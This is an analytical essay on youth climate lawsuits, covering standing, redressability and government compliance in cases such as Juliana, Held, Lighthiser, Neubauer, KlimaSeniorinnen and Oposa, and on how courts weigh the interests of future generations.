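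Israel remains the most informative case because members of the Knesset said they wanted the commission gone for interfering in their work. This supports a narrower claim than the one about strong powers in general, that a proxy is in danger when it can obstruct the people who decide whether to renew it. Hungary neither confirms nor refutes this, because the majority that demoted Fülöp was reorganising most of the state at the time, and his demotion may have been incidental to that.

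## When can young people sue over harm that lies mostly in the future?

A parliament can close or demote an office that represents future generations, as Israel's and Hungary's did, but it can't easily close the courts. Since the early 1990s, children and young adults in several countries have asked judges to make governments protect forests or the climate. Young people who sue don't need a minister to appoint them or a parliament to renew their budget, but they do need standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Courts usually grant it to people who can show that something has already hurt them.

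### Getting into a federal court

American federal courts can hear only real disputes between parties, a limit that comes from Article III of the Constitution. Judges apply it through three conditions, which the Ninth Circuit's *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out:

1. the plaintiff has a concrete injury of their own (injury);
2. the conduct they are challenging caused it (causation);
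3. a court order would probably remedy it (redressability).

If one plaintiff meets all three conditions, the case can go ahead, even if the other plaintiffs do not.

One of the fisheries from the earlier example would pass because it has lost £3 million, the loss comes from pollution the government allowed, and an order to enforce the limit would stop it. A woman born eighty years from now would fail the injury requirement, however large her loss. The Juliana judges cite an earlier case in which environmentalists lost because they could say only that serious effects of climate change "may" arrive at some point.

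The test therefore favours people who suffer concentrated harm. Children and young people make useful plaintiffs because some already have asthma or flooded homes, and they will also live through decades of later harm. Our Children's Trust, a non-profit law firm, has represented young people in most of the leading American cases. As long as donors keep funding it, the firm deals with Olson's problem of who pays for the campaign.

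### Juliana and the limits of a court order

Twenty-one young people, an environmental organisation and a "representative of future generations" sued the federal government in 2015. They said that the government had permitted and subsidised fossil fuels for over 50 years while knowing the dangers, and had violated a constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". They asked the court to declare that the government had violated this right, and to order it to produce a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

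The government hardly disputed the facts. The record showed that the Johnson administration had warned about fossil fuel emissions in 1965 and that a 1983 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report had projected two degrees of warming by 2040. The lawsuit brought these old documents together and led federal judges to confirm in writing what the government had known.

All three conditions came up on appeal:

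**Injury.** One plaintiff, Jaime B., said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home and separated her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Another, Levi D., had evacuated his coastal home several times because of floods. The government objected that climate change affects everyone, but the judges replied that the number of victims doesn't matter if each injury is concrete and personal. Since these injuries were enough, the judges did not have to decide whether anyone could sue for future generations.

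**Causation.** The United States produced over 25 per cent of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012 and about 15 per cent at the time of the ruling. About a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters, where companies need the government's permission. The judges thought this was enough evidence of causation for the case to continue.

The plaintiffs lost on **redressability**, by two votes to one. The Ninth Circuit requires that the order plaintiffs seek be substantially likely to help and that the court have the power to make it. The majority thought a declaration alone would probably comfort the plaintiffs without reducing their injuries. It also doubted that an order to stop promoting fossil fuels would help, because the plaintiffs' own experts said the problem required transforming the country's whole energy system.

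But the majority held that the court lacked the power to order the plan the plaintiffs wanted. Any effective plan, it reasoned, would involve choices about how much to spend on public transport and how quickly to switch to renewable energy, and the Constitution leaves such choices to elected politicians. The plaintiffs suggested that the court could order a plan and let the government fill in the details. The majority replied that a judge would still have to decide whether the plan was good enough and supervise it for many decades. The experts had proposed a target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but the court could not determine from this what to order.

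Judge Josephine Staton dissented. EHS Daily Advisor (2020), a trade publication, quotes her objection to the government's claim that it had an "absolute and unreviewable power to destroy the Nation". She thought that the Constitution protected the country's survival, and that an order which slowed climate change would count as redress even if it did not stop it. The majority replied that the end of the Republic would hurt all citizens equally, so no individual would have the distinct injury that standing requires. This is an awkward result. A flood gives the owner of a damaged house a case, but a disaster that ended the country would not give anyone one. (A lawsuit over an AI risk that threatened everybody alike would meet the same obstacle.)

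The majority also had to explain why Massachusetts had been able to sue the EPA in 2007 for refusing to regulate emissions from cars. Massachusetts is a state, which courts treat more generously than a private person, and it was asserting a procedural right to have the agency consider its request properly. A plaintiff with a procedural right needs to show only some possibility that the agency would reconsider. Procedural duties, which looked like a weakness of the Welsh Act, are therefore an advantage in an American court, though the plaintiff still needs a concrete interest of their own that the procedure protects.

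Because the plaintiffs had lost on redressability, they could try again by asking for less. Hayes and Peltz (2020), in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit’s Juliana Decision*, point out that the majority could instead have declared climate change a "political question", which would have kept all constitutional climate claims out of the western federal courts. In 2023 the trial judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and at the end of the year she allowed them to go ahead with their request for a declaration but not an injunction. In 2024 the appeals court ordered her to dismiss the case. Jaffe (2025), in *The Prospects For Climate Change Litigation Against the United States Government*, writes that this second dismissal made him more sceptical about citizens' climate lawsuits. The case ended without a trial after almost ten years, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March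 2025.

After Juliana, plaintiffs have the difficult task of challenging enough government conduct to account for their harm, but not so much that a court can't order a remedy. In 2013 the appeals court that later decided Juliana rejected a case about five oil refineries in Washington State because their effect on the global climate was too small to detect. The Juliana plaintiffs challenged enough of federal policy to show causation, but the remedy they needed was too broad for a court.

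### Held and the advantage of a state constitution

The plaintiffs in Held v. Montana challenged a single state law that banned regulators from considering climate change when they reviewed the environmental effects of a project such as a coal mine. Montana's constitution, unlike the federal one, gives people a right to a "clean and healthful environment". It also requires the state to maintain that environment for present and future generations. State courts also set their own rules on standing, although Montana's are similar to the federal ones.

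Truthdig's *Young Climate Plaintiffs Suing Trump Aren’t Giving Up, Despite Setback* describes the seven-day trial in June 2023. Young Montanans told the court how heat, floods, wildfires and smoke had affected them, and scientists and doctors gave expert evidence. Judge Kathy Seeley ruled that the law was unconstitutional. She found that every additional ton of greenhouse gas increases the plaintiffs' exposure to harm, now and in the future. This finding counters Montana's argument that one state's emissions are too small to count.

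Redress was much easier than in Juliana. Before the trial, Seeley had refused to consider ordering a plan to cut the state's emissions, so the remaining question was whether the ban should stand. A judge can strike down a law without having to supervise anyone for decades afterwards. The Montana Supreme Court affirmed her ruling 6–1 in December 2024 and agreed that the right to a healthful environment includes a stable climate. The dissenting justice thought the plaintiffs lacked standing.

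The remedy was also modest, because the ruling lets regulators consider a coal mine's emissions but did not forbid them to approve the mine. Several of the same young people have since brought a second case in state court against Montana's laws on environmental reviews and air quality, according to KBZK's *Federal appeals court denies request to revive youth climate lawsuit*.

The decision in Held v. Montana rests on injuries to people who are alive. The state constitution's words about future generations help explain why the right exists, but the case did not need unborn people as parties.

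### Lighthiser and the search for a smaller target

Ten of the Held plaintiffs and twelve other young people sued in May 2025 to challenge three executive orders in which President Trump told federal agencies to promote fossil fuels. They asked the court to stop agencies from carrying out the orders, a more traditional request than asking for a plan.

In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, Judge Dana Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana heard two days of evidence in September 2025. The government called no witnesses. The decision describes what several plaintiffs had experienced. Joseph Lee has asthma, and smoke and heat in California keep him indoors. Avery McRae had to evacuate for three hurricanes in Florida within a year. A flood in 2022 damaged a veterinary clinic owned by the family of another plaintiff, J.M. The judge accepted these as injuries and agreed that a greater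 risk of future harm can be one too. Plaintiffs don't have to wait until all the damage has happened, provided the risk is substantial or the harm is close. American law therefore allows some claims about future harm, but only from people who would suffer it themselves.

On causation, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that the orders would add 205 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2027 and 510 million by 2035. The government pointed out that 205 million tons is a fraction of one per cent (about 0.55 per cent) of global energy emissions, which exceed 37 billion tons. Christensen still considered the added emissions a meaningful contribution, smaller than that from half a century of American energy policy but much larger than that from five refineries.

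Christensen then considered whether stopping the orders would help. The Supreme Court had recently let fuel producers challenge rules that required carmakers to sell more electric cars, on the grounds that even one extra dollar of revenue would count as redress. If a dollar was enough, he wrote, then preventing 205 million tons of pollution should be too. Fuel companies can get into court easily because they can calculate what a climate rule costs them and need only argue that they would sell more petrol without it.

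The plaintiffs again lost because of limits on the court's power. To enforce the injunction, Christensen would have had to examine every climate-related decision by twelve agencies since January 2025 and decide whether it carried out one of the three orders. Some decisions did not mention the orders, and others relied on several authorities. He thought this amounted to hundreds of lawsuits in one. In October 2025 he "reluctantly" dismissed the case because of Juliana, adding that he would welcome its return if the appeals court disagreed.

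In *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal in April and unanimously upheld the dismissal on 2 June, in a short unpublished opinion that does not serve as precedent. Their ruling was less favorable to the plaintiffs than the trial judge's. Because agencies weigh many factors in their decisions, the judges considered it speculative that the executive orders had caused the decisions that would lead to the emissions. They also thought that blocking the orders might achieve nothing, because agencies could do similar things under other legal powers. They did not decide whether the plaintiffs had an injury.

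| | Injury | Causation | Redressability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana, appeals court, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Held, Montana courts, 2023–2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lighthiser, trial court, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lighthiser, appeals court, 2026 | Not decided | No | No |

The appeals court's view of causation seems too strict. If an agency promotes coal after a president orders it to, the order probably influenced the agency. But the judges' argument about the remedy was stronger, because someone would have had to work out which decisions resulted from the orders.

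On 10 August 2026 the full appeals court declined to rehear the case. Public Justice (2026), which helped to represent the plaintiffs, called the ruling the first by a federal appeals court to deny judges the power to review an unconstitutional executive order. That assumes the orders were unconstitutional, which no court had decided. Julia Olson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, made the more practical complaint that the judges had told children to file hundreds of separate cases, according to Common Dreams' *Appellate Court Tosses Youth Case Against 'Unconstitutional' Trump Orders Fueling Climate Crisis*. A government department can defend hundreds of cases more easily than a non-profit law firm can bring them.

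The judges answered that Congress has set procedures for challenging agency decisions, and that courts normally take such challenges one at a time. The National Law Review had drawn the same lesson from the trial court's ruling and advised future plaintiffs to challenge specific, final agency decisions and to rely on the text of statutes.

Young people have now tried part of this advice. On 16 November 2026, 21 of them, aged from one to 27, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to overturn the EPA's repeal of most of a 2024 rule limiting carbon emissions from power plants. Sixteen of them had been plaintiffs in Lighthiser (Drugmand, 2026, *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*). Our Children's Trust says the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than California or Australia emits from energy. If that is right, the plaintiffs may have found conduct that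 is large enough to matter and that a court can stop with a single order.

The petitioners' case could still fail on the substance because it relies on constitutional rights to life and liberty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Lighthiser v. Trump Kids' Climate Suit* (2026), a post on a legal blog, predicted that narrower suits might meet the standing requirement but would probably still fail, since current law is firmly against constitutional claims of this kind. Even with standing, plaintiffs in federal court need a right that the judge can apply, and Montana's constitution contains one that the federal Constitution lacks.

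### Future freedom as a present right

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has treated future harm as a present legal problem. Luisa Neubauer and other young people challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 but did not set adequate targets for later years. In March 2021 the court ruled partly in their favour.

The court started from the idea of a carbon budget, the total amount a country can still emit while doing its share to limit global warming. It used an estimate that Germany had 6.7 billion tonnes left from 2020, most of which the law would have let the country use by 2030. Because the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, later governments would then have to make drastic cuts within a short time. Almost everything people do involves some emissions, including travelling, heating a home and running a business,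 so these cuts would restrict almost every kind of freedom. Someone aged 15 in 2021 would face the restrictions at 25, when it would be too late to complain because most of the budget would be gone.

The court therefore held that the 2019 law already affected the young people's fundamental rights. They could sue even though millions of others were in the same position. The court also refused to let the government excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions, an issue that had worried the American judges. It did not say how quickly emissions should fall after 2030, but it told parliament to set out the later cuts in more detail by the end of 2022.

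In Germany, the young people's claim about future freedom succeeded, but they lost their argument that the state was already failing in its duty to protect their lives and health. The judges thought the government had some latitude in how it met this duty, and that its policy was not plainly inadequate.

The judges also made clear that the complainants were defending their own rights, and that people not yet born have no individual fundamental rights under German law. The constitution mentions the state's responsibility to future generations, but no unborn person can enforce this duty.

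South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in August 2024. Teenagers had brought the first case in 2020, and a later one included small children and a claimant who was still in the womb when his family filed it. Korean law required emissions to fall by at least 35 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030, and the government had set the target at 40 per cent. The law also required carbon neutrality by 2050, but there were no numerical targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges unanimously held that this gap failed to protect people's constitutional right to a healthy environment, because it could push an excessive burden into the future. They did not strike down the 2030 target.

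The German and Korean approach suits a problem with a limited budget, because what one generation uses up is no longer available to the next. It is less suited to a harm that might never happen. If a government weakens a safety rule and raises the risk of an accident in 2060 by an uncertain amount, it is hard to say which freedom the government has taken from a teenager alive today.

### An association in Strasbourg

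In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a Swiss association as a plaintiff but turned away four of its individual members. The association, KlimaSeniorinnen, is made up of more than 2,000 older women, who are at particular risk of dying in heatwaves. The association and the four members had argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change.

To bring such a case, an individual must show that climate change exposes them to severe harm and that they have a pressing need for protection that other measures do not meet. The court made this test strict because otherwise almost anyone in Europe could sue. None of the four women met it, although they had described how heatwaves affected their health.

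The association did not have to show that any of its members would qualify. It had to be lawfully established, genuine and representative, and its purposes had to include defending the human rights of its members or other affected people against climate change. The court found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had no adequate carbon budget or equivalent limit on emissions.

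This helps with Olson's problem because no member had to pursue the case alone, and an association can continue after its older members die. In principle, a group concerned with harm in 2080 could sue under the same rule, but it would have to represent living people whom climate change threatens. The court discussed the burden on later generations at some length but enforced only the rights of living people.

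Six young Portuguese people lost their case, Duarte Agostinho, on the same day. They had sued Portugal and 32 other countries, arguing that emissions cross borders. The court held that a country does not have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its emissions affect them, so the claims against the other 32 countries failed. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. The judges did not consider whether the six had suffered enough to qualify as victims.

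This ruling seriously limits the use of courts to enforce international commitments. When a country breaks a promise about emissions, many of the people it harms live elsewhere, and under the ruling they can't sue that country in Strasbourg. They depend on people inside the country, its compliance constituency, to bring the case.

### Suing for people not yet born

Only the Philippine Supreme Court, in Oposa v. Factoran (1993), clearly allowed children to sue on behalf of people not yet born. The children, acting through their parents, asked for all the country's logging licences to be cancelled. They said the licences covered 3.89 million hectares, the country was losing about 200,000 hectares of forest a year, and little forest would be left by the end of the decade.

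The Philippine constitution requires the state to protect people's right to a "balanced and healthful ecology". The trial judge had thought this right too vague to enforce and dismissed the children's case as a political matter. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal, holding that each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next, and that the children could therefore sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for future generations. In 2010 the court adopted this principle in its procedural rules, which let any Filipino citizen bring an environmental case on behalf of unborn generations.

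The ruling is less radical than it sounds. The children were alive and stood to lose the forests within their own lifetimes, so the court could have let them sue without mentioning the unborn. The court also decided only that the case could proceed; it cancelled no licences. Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed with the result but worried that such a broad right gave courts no specific standard to apply. The Juliana majority later raised a similar concern.

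The cases can be sorted by whose interest the court was willing to consider:

| Whose interest | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present injuries of living people | Held | Won |
| | KlimaSeniorinnen | The association won, the individuals did not |
| | Juliana, Lighthiser | Lost on standing |
| Future freedom or protection of living young people | Neubauer | Won in part |
| | South Korea | Won in part |
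| The unborn, alongside living children | Oposa | Won the right to proceed |

Duarte Agostinho is left out because the court did not get past the question of jurisdiction. Four of the five cases in which plaintiffs won something depended on people who were already alive, and in practice the fifth, Oposa, did too. A lawyer who can choose clients would therefore be wise to represent a child who has asthma rather than an unborn generation.

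For some purposes this hardly matters. A child who was ten in 2026 will be 84 in 2100, so a court that considers her whole life also considers most of this century. A cut in emissions that protects her will usually also protect people born after her. But her interests and theirs can differ. She might prefer sea walls that will last eighty years to an expensive energy policy whose main benefits come in two hundred years. And a danger that begins after her death does not injure her, even if it is certain.

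### Should judges decide this at all?

The main objection to these lawsuits is that unelected judges would be making policy. The Juliana majority accepted that climate change was a grave danger but said the plaintiffs should take their case to Congress and the voters, who can replace politicians. Some defendants make the objection in more partisan terms. KBZK reported that, after the Lighthiser appeal, Montana's attorney general called the case an attempt to impose a liberal climate agenda.

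The usual reply to the judges' advice is that the plaintiffs have no vote. The youngest plaintiff in Lighthiser was seven when KBZK listed their ages, and will have to wait years to vote. People born in 2060 can never vote on the energy policy of the 2020s. Courts already protect other groups that lose elections, such as religious minorities and prisoners, which is partly what constitutional rights are for. The European and Korean judges both accepted a version of this argument, noting that later generations will suffer most from climate change but have little or no part in today's decisions. The European court added that democracy means more than the will of the majority.

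The reply that children can't vote has some force, but it proves less than the plaintiffs need. Children can't vote on schools or pensions either, and few people think judges should therefore set the education budget. Lacking a vote is a good reason for someone to speak on a child's behalf, but it doesn't help a judge decide how fast coal plants should close. Some of the plaintiffs in these cases were also adults who could vote. Judges belong to the present generation just as politicians do, and they have no special knowledge of what people in 2060 will want.

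Whether these suits succeed depends largely on what the court would have to order. Montana's judges struck down one law, while Germany's and South Korea's told legislators to fill a gap in a timetable. These orders left most decisions to elected politicians, much as Ekeli's proposal to delay bills would. The Juliana plaintiffs wanted judges to approve a plan for the whole American energy system, and it is easier to see why a court would refuse that. The majority in that case still conceded that such an order could well prompt politicians to act.

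The German judges also had a specific standard for judging the government. Parliament had written the Paris Agreement's temperature goal into the 2019 law, and the court accepted that goal as a legitimate way to define the constitution's duty to protect the climate. It could then compare the goal with the remaining carbon budget. The American judges had only a general right to life and liberty, with no agreed figure for how much warming would violate it. A court can therefore enforce an international commitment more easily when the legislature has already adopted it in domestic law, with numbers and dates, because the judges can then hold politicians to a standard set by the legislature.

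## Do governments obey these rulings, and do they keep their climate commitments as a result?

A court that rules against a government usually depends on that government to carry out the ruling. Four of the climate cases that went well for the plaintiffs are old enough for us to see what happened next: Held in Montana, Neubauer in Germany, KlimaSeniorinnen in Switzerland, and Navahine in Hawaii, which the parties settled before trial.

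After a win in court, the law might change, emissions might fall, or the country might keep a promise it made to other countries. Any of these can happen without the others. A parliament can adopt a strict target and miss it, and emissions can fall because a steelworks has closed. It can also be hard to say whether a country has kept its promise under the Paris Agreement, because the agreement requires each country to set its own target, report on it and take measures towards it, but does not strictly require hitting it.

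### Montana changes the law again

The Montana Supreme Court's December 2024 decision in *Held v. Montana* required less than many people assumed. It stopped the state from enforcing its ban on considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. *Two Pivotal Montana Supreme Court Decisions Impact Industry*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, notes that the court rejected much of what the plaintiffs had asked for. According to the legal guide Chambers, the court did not adopt the trial judge's conclusion that "every ton" of carbon dioxide from a project made its permit unconstitutional. In a later case, the court said that *Held* did not require the state's environment department to analyse emissions for every decision, or to regulate them in air quality permits. Legislators copied that passage into the preamble of a 2025 law, *SB 221*.

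Republicans, who control the legislature, had begun looking for ways to limit the decision within a month, according to Inside Climate News' *In Montana, Republican State Legislators Fight Back After Successful Youth Climate Lawsuit*. On 1 May 2025 Governor Greg Gianforte signed five bills on environmental reviews. Flathead Beacon reported his argument that the Held rulings would otherwise have affected the energy sector when electricity was already getting much more expensive. The main changes from that session were:

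- House Bill 270 took out the language that the court had struck down. Missoula Current reported unanimous agreement on it.
- Senate Bill 221 requires an inventory of six greenhouse gases in reviews of energy projects, but tells agencies not to regulate them and not to count "upstream" or "downstream" emissions.
- House Bill 285 removed large parts of the Montana Environmental Policy Act, the 1971 law that requires the reviews.
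- House Bill 291 forbids state agencies to set air quality standards stricter than the federal ones.

When a company applies to open a coal mine, the state now has to list the gases that the mine itself would emit. It presumably leaves out the emissions from burning the coal, which are usually far larger, and it can't use the list to demand cuts. House Bill 291 may matter more over time, because the federal standards that now limit how strict Montana's can be are getting weaker. For example, the EPA has repealed most of its 2024 power plant rule.

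On 10 December 2025, thirteen of the Held plaintiffs asked the Montana Supreme Court directly to strike down the last three of these laws. Five justices refused on 23 December without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. *Montana Supreme Court Denies Held Plaintiffs' Bid to Block Laws* (Eggert, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Cory Swanson saw no emergency. He noted that the plaintiffs had waited seven months after the laws took effect, and told them to start in a lower court.

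They did so on 16 January 2026, with three more young people. In late November 2026 the district court had still not ruled on the laws, according to Our Children's Trust's *Montana Youth Enforce Supreme Court Climate Victory*. The judge had refused to move the case to another county or to let three chambers of commerce join it. The state was trying to appeal the refusal to move the case, and was waiting for a ruling on its request to dismiss part of it.

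The ruling has probably not reduced Montana's emissions, since agencies can count greenhouse gases but can't act on the count. It also had little to do with international commitments. The plaintiffs relied on the state constitution, and Montana has promised nothing to other countries. (President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement in January 2025.)

### Did the plaintiffs lose the war?

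Shearer argues in *Are Youth Plaintiffs Winning the Court Battle but Losing the Climate War?* that young Montanans may be worse off than before they sued. In Shearer's account, legislators responded to Held by making it optional to evaluate emissions and restricting what agencies could do with the results.

That seems wrong about the issue the plaintiffs litigated. Before Held, agencies could not consider greenhouse gases. If the Flathead Beacon's description of Senate Bill 221 is right, agencies must now list these gases for energy projects. This is a small improvement, but it may not have been worth five years in court, because nobody can use the list.

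Better evidence for Shearer's view comes from House Bills 285 and 291, which weakened environmental rules that the case was not about. It is less clear that Held caused them, because the legislature had already narrowed the same act in 2011 and again in 2023, before the trial, and might have passed something similar anyway. But legislators linked the bills to the case. E&E News' *Montana lawmakers blunt group’s historic court win on climate* quotes the House speaker, Brandon Ler, complaining that the plaintiffs had tried to turn the act into "a tool to deny permits and block development". Ler sponsored one of the bills and has since joined the new lawsuit as a defendant. The ruling mobilised the people who stood to lose from it, as Chaudoin's model would predict.

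The plaintiffs still have the court's finding that the state constitution protects a stable climate, and legislators can't repeal that with an ordinary bill. Our Children's Trust argues that the factual findings from the first case also still bind the state, so the plaintiffs should not have to prove again that climate change is hurting them. *Taking Off the "Blindfold"* (Gazeley, 2026) explores the public trust doctrine, an old rule that governments must protect certain natural resources, as another possible basis for such claims.

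So it is too early to say that they have lost overall. But delay helps the state, which can keep issuing permits in the meantime. The first case took from March 2020 to December 2024. If the second takes as long, it will end in late 2030.

### Hawaii agrees to a plan

Navahine ended better, at least in the terms of its settlement. Thirteen young people sued Hawaii's transport department in 2022, arguing that the state had no reasonable prospect of meeting its legal target of net-negative emissions by 2045. Transport was the state's largest source of greenhouse gases, and Sierra Club's *Youths Win Landmark Settlement in Hawai'i* cites state data projecting that transport emissions would rise by 41 per cent by 2030. The sides settled in June 2024, days before the trial.

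The department made a court-enforceable agreement to cut emissions from ground transport, and from sea and air travel between the islands, to zero by 2045. According to the National Sea Grant Law Center, the department had to publish a plan within a year. It must also report on progress every year and revise the plan every five years until 2045, with at least 30 days for public comment on each update.

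These terms make it much easier to notice a breach. The Hawaii Department of Transportation's *Navahine vs. Department of Transportation Settlement Terms Master Deadlines Tracker* (2024) is a spreadsheet that lists each obligation with its deadline, status and accountable person. Anyone can see from it whether the department has missed a deadline, without knowing what the climate will be in 2045.

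The department released a draft on 27 June 2025, slightly late. An interviewee in Connecticut Public's *After landmark youth climate settlement, Hawaii releases zero emissions plan* (2025) called it "a work in progress". The final plan followed later that year. Its 2030 target is a 50 per cent cut from 2005 levels, according to Maui Now, but the legislature had set that target in 2018. So the settlement has mostly made the department plan for goals the state already had.

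The plan still needs money, and E&E News' *Hawaii to develop plan to zero out transportation emissions* reported in January 2026 that the legislature had yet to settle its cost and funding. In June 2026, *Two Years Later* (Shin 2026), an update from the plaintiffs' lawyers, described a move from planning to implementation, but it is too early to expect much change in emissions. Legal Planet's *The Hawaii Youth Climate Settlement* (2024) warned that the agreement would not be easy to enforce. A judge can tell whether the department has published a report on time, but it is harder to decide whether the department has taken "any actions necessary" to reach zero emissions when the legislature controls its budget and residents choose their own cars.

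Shearer thinks the two states differed because Hawaii's government was willing to act and Montana's was not, and this probably explains most of the difference. But willing governments also have the least need for lawsuits. The lawsuit still seems to have made some difference in Hawaii, where the department had fought the case for two years and emissions were rising.

### Germany raises its targets and loosens the rules

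Of the four governments, Germany's responded fastest. Within months, well before the Constitutional Court's deadline, parliament set out the emissions cuts for the years after 2030. It also raised the 2030 target, which the court had not required.

| | 2019 law | After the 2021 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions by 2030, from 1990 | 55% | 65% |
| Cut by 2040 | No target | 88% |
| Climate neutrality | 2050 | 2045 |

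The ruling almost certainly brought the change forward, but other pressures contributed. The European Union had just raised its target for 2030, so Germany would have had to do more in any case. A federal election was also five months away, and the Greens were doing well in the polls.

A second amendment, in force since 17 July 2024, kept these targets but changed the procedure that applies when emissions are too high. Previously, each sector, such as transport or buildings, had an annual limit, and the responsible ministry had to produce an emergency programme if its sector exceeded that limit. The annual limits now cover the economy as a whole.

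There is a reasonable case for judging emissions as a whole rather than by sector. The German sustainability council's *Stellungnahme zur Verfassungsbeschwerde 1 BvR 1699/24* (RNE, 2025) notes that a tonne of emissions has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a car or a factory, and that some sectors can change faster than others. But the council also thinks that sector targets make it clear who is responsible and can stop ministries from leaving the problem to one another. A transport minister who misses a transport target has to explain the failure, but can blame other ministers when the country misses a national one.

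The Constitutional Court received four constitutional complaints about the amended law and asked the government's independent climate experts for their views. They replied in *Stellungnahme des Expertenrats für Klimafragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (Expertenrat für Klimafragen, 2025). At least one complaint was still pending in July 2026, when the complainants' lawyers, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), told the court that a new heating law illustrated the damage the 2024 amendment had done.

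Environmental groups have also won a ruling from Germany's Federal Administrative Court. *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2026) held that the national targets are legally binding and that environmental associations can sue to make the government supplement its climate programme. The plaintiffs in Neubauer had to show that the law threatened their own future freedom, whereas an association can now simply argue that the programme falls short of a target parliament adopted.

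Germany's emissions have fallen since the ruling, to roughly 48 per cent below 1990 levels in 2024. They were already falling before it, and weak industrial output and high gas prices explain part of the later drop. The outlook is worse. A 2026 country report by Avosetta, a group of environmental lawyers, says the governing coalition endorsed up to 20 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations by 2030, twice what the previous coalition had planned. It adds that the Climate Action Tracker, which rates countries' policies, considers the coalition's plans insufficient to meet the legal targets. Under the Paris Agreement, Germany shares a joint target with the rest of the European Union. The Neubauer ruling led parliament to promise larger emissions cuts at home, and falling short of them would make the joint target harder to reach.

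### Switzerland says it has done enough

The Swiss case is the closest of the four to enforcing an international commitment, because countries that join the European Convention on Human Rights agree to carry out the Strasbourg court's final judgments. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) calls the Swiss ruling, KlimaSeniorinnen, the first binding international judgment to find that a state had breached its climate obligations.

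Within about two months of the judgment, the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, had adopted a declaration accusing the court of "judicial activism". Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen* describes calls to reform the Convention system or leave it. In August 2024 the government said it remained committed to the Convention, but that Switzerland already met the judgment's requirements on climate policy. It also opposed letting associations bring more climate cases.

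The Swiss government could cite some new laws, including a revised act on carbon dioxide and an act on climate targets and innovation, both in force from January 2025. But International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* notes that these laws were passed before the judgment. Switzerland also promised in January 2025 to cut emissions by at least 65 per cent from 1990 levels by 2035, but it had to submit a new target under the Paris Agreement around then anyway. The government paid the association's €80,000 in costs on time.

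The Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the Council of Europe's member governments, including Switzerland's, supervises compliance with the court's judgments. The Committee can keep a case open, pass interim resolutions and send unresolved questions back to the court, as UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court’s climate change judgment* (2025) explains.

Much of the Committee's information comes from the people who won the case and their allies. EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space take 2* reports that the association, three groups of NGOs and Switzerland's human rights institution all submitted objections to the government's claim that it had complied. The association had filed its fourth submission by early 2026. This resembles what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight, in which overseers rely on outsiders to report violations, but the Committee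 is made up of diplomats whose own governments may not want strict supervision of climate policy.

The Committee reviewed the case in March and September 2025. At the second meeting it invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent body to monitor its climate policy. Some commentators thought the Committee had been too quick to accept other parts of Switzerland's case. The UK Human Rights Blog replied that these critics underrated a gradual, diplomatic process. It also argued that the court should have left Switzerland more discretion.

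On 30 September 2026 Switzerland told the Committee that it would not set up the body. Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026) reports that the government instead offered regular meetings between ministers and ProClim, a scientific network, and said it would consider whether to clarify the rules on its internal monitoring after 2030. Greenpeace supported the lawsuit, so it is not a neutral source, but Boillet and Blattner also see the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance.

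An independent climate council would be a familiar kind of proxy with no power to punish anyone. Blick's *Bekommt die Schweiz Klima-Kontrolleure?* describes the British version as having eight scientific members, about 40 staff and a budget of six to seven million pounds, several times the Welsh Commissioner's. Greenpeace's climate expert told the paper that he did not want a Swiss council to be able to impose sanctions. Mike Egger, a member of parliament for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, still dismissed the proposal as a "self-help group" for the left and the Greens. He is right that the government already publishes a great deal about climate policy, but its own officials write those reports. The association's lawyer, Cordelia Bähr, argues that a council's purpose is to check the policy independently and continuously.

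In early December 2026, a news agency report in Südostschweiz, *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*, said that the Council of Europe wanted Switzerland to do more on climate protection. Two and a half years after the judgment, it is hard to identify any Swiss climate law or cut in carbon dioxide emissions that resulted from it.

### How a promise to other countries reaches a judge

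In many countries, citizens can't sue the government just for breaking a treaty. Courts have mostly considered the Paris Agreement indirectly.

A parliament can make a climate agreement's goal enforceable in national courts by writing it into a statute, as Germany's did. The weakness is that parliament can later amend the statute, which the German parliament did in 2024.

Judges can also use the agreement to interpret a right that people already have, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The court used states' climate agreements to work out what protecting the right to private and family life requires, although that right doesn't mention carbon budgets. Reich (2025), in *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Choice Between Imperfect Options*, treats this as a way of keeping the European Convention on Human Rights relevant during the climate crisis. Such a ruling is harder for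 a government to undo, because it can't amend the Convention alone. But it also annoys politicians more, since they can say, as many Swiss politicians did, that they never agreed to that interpretation.

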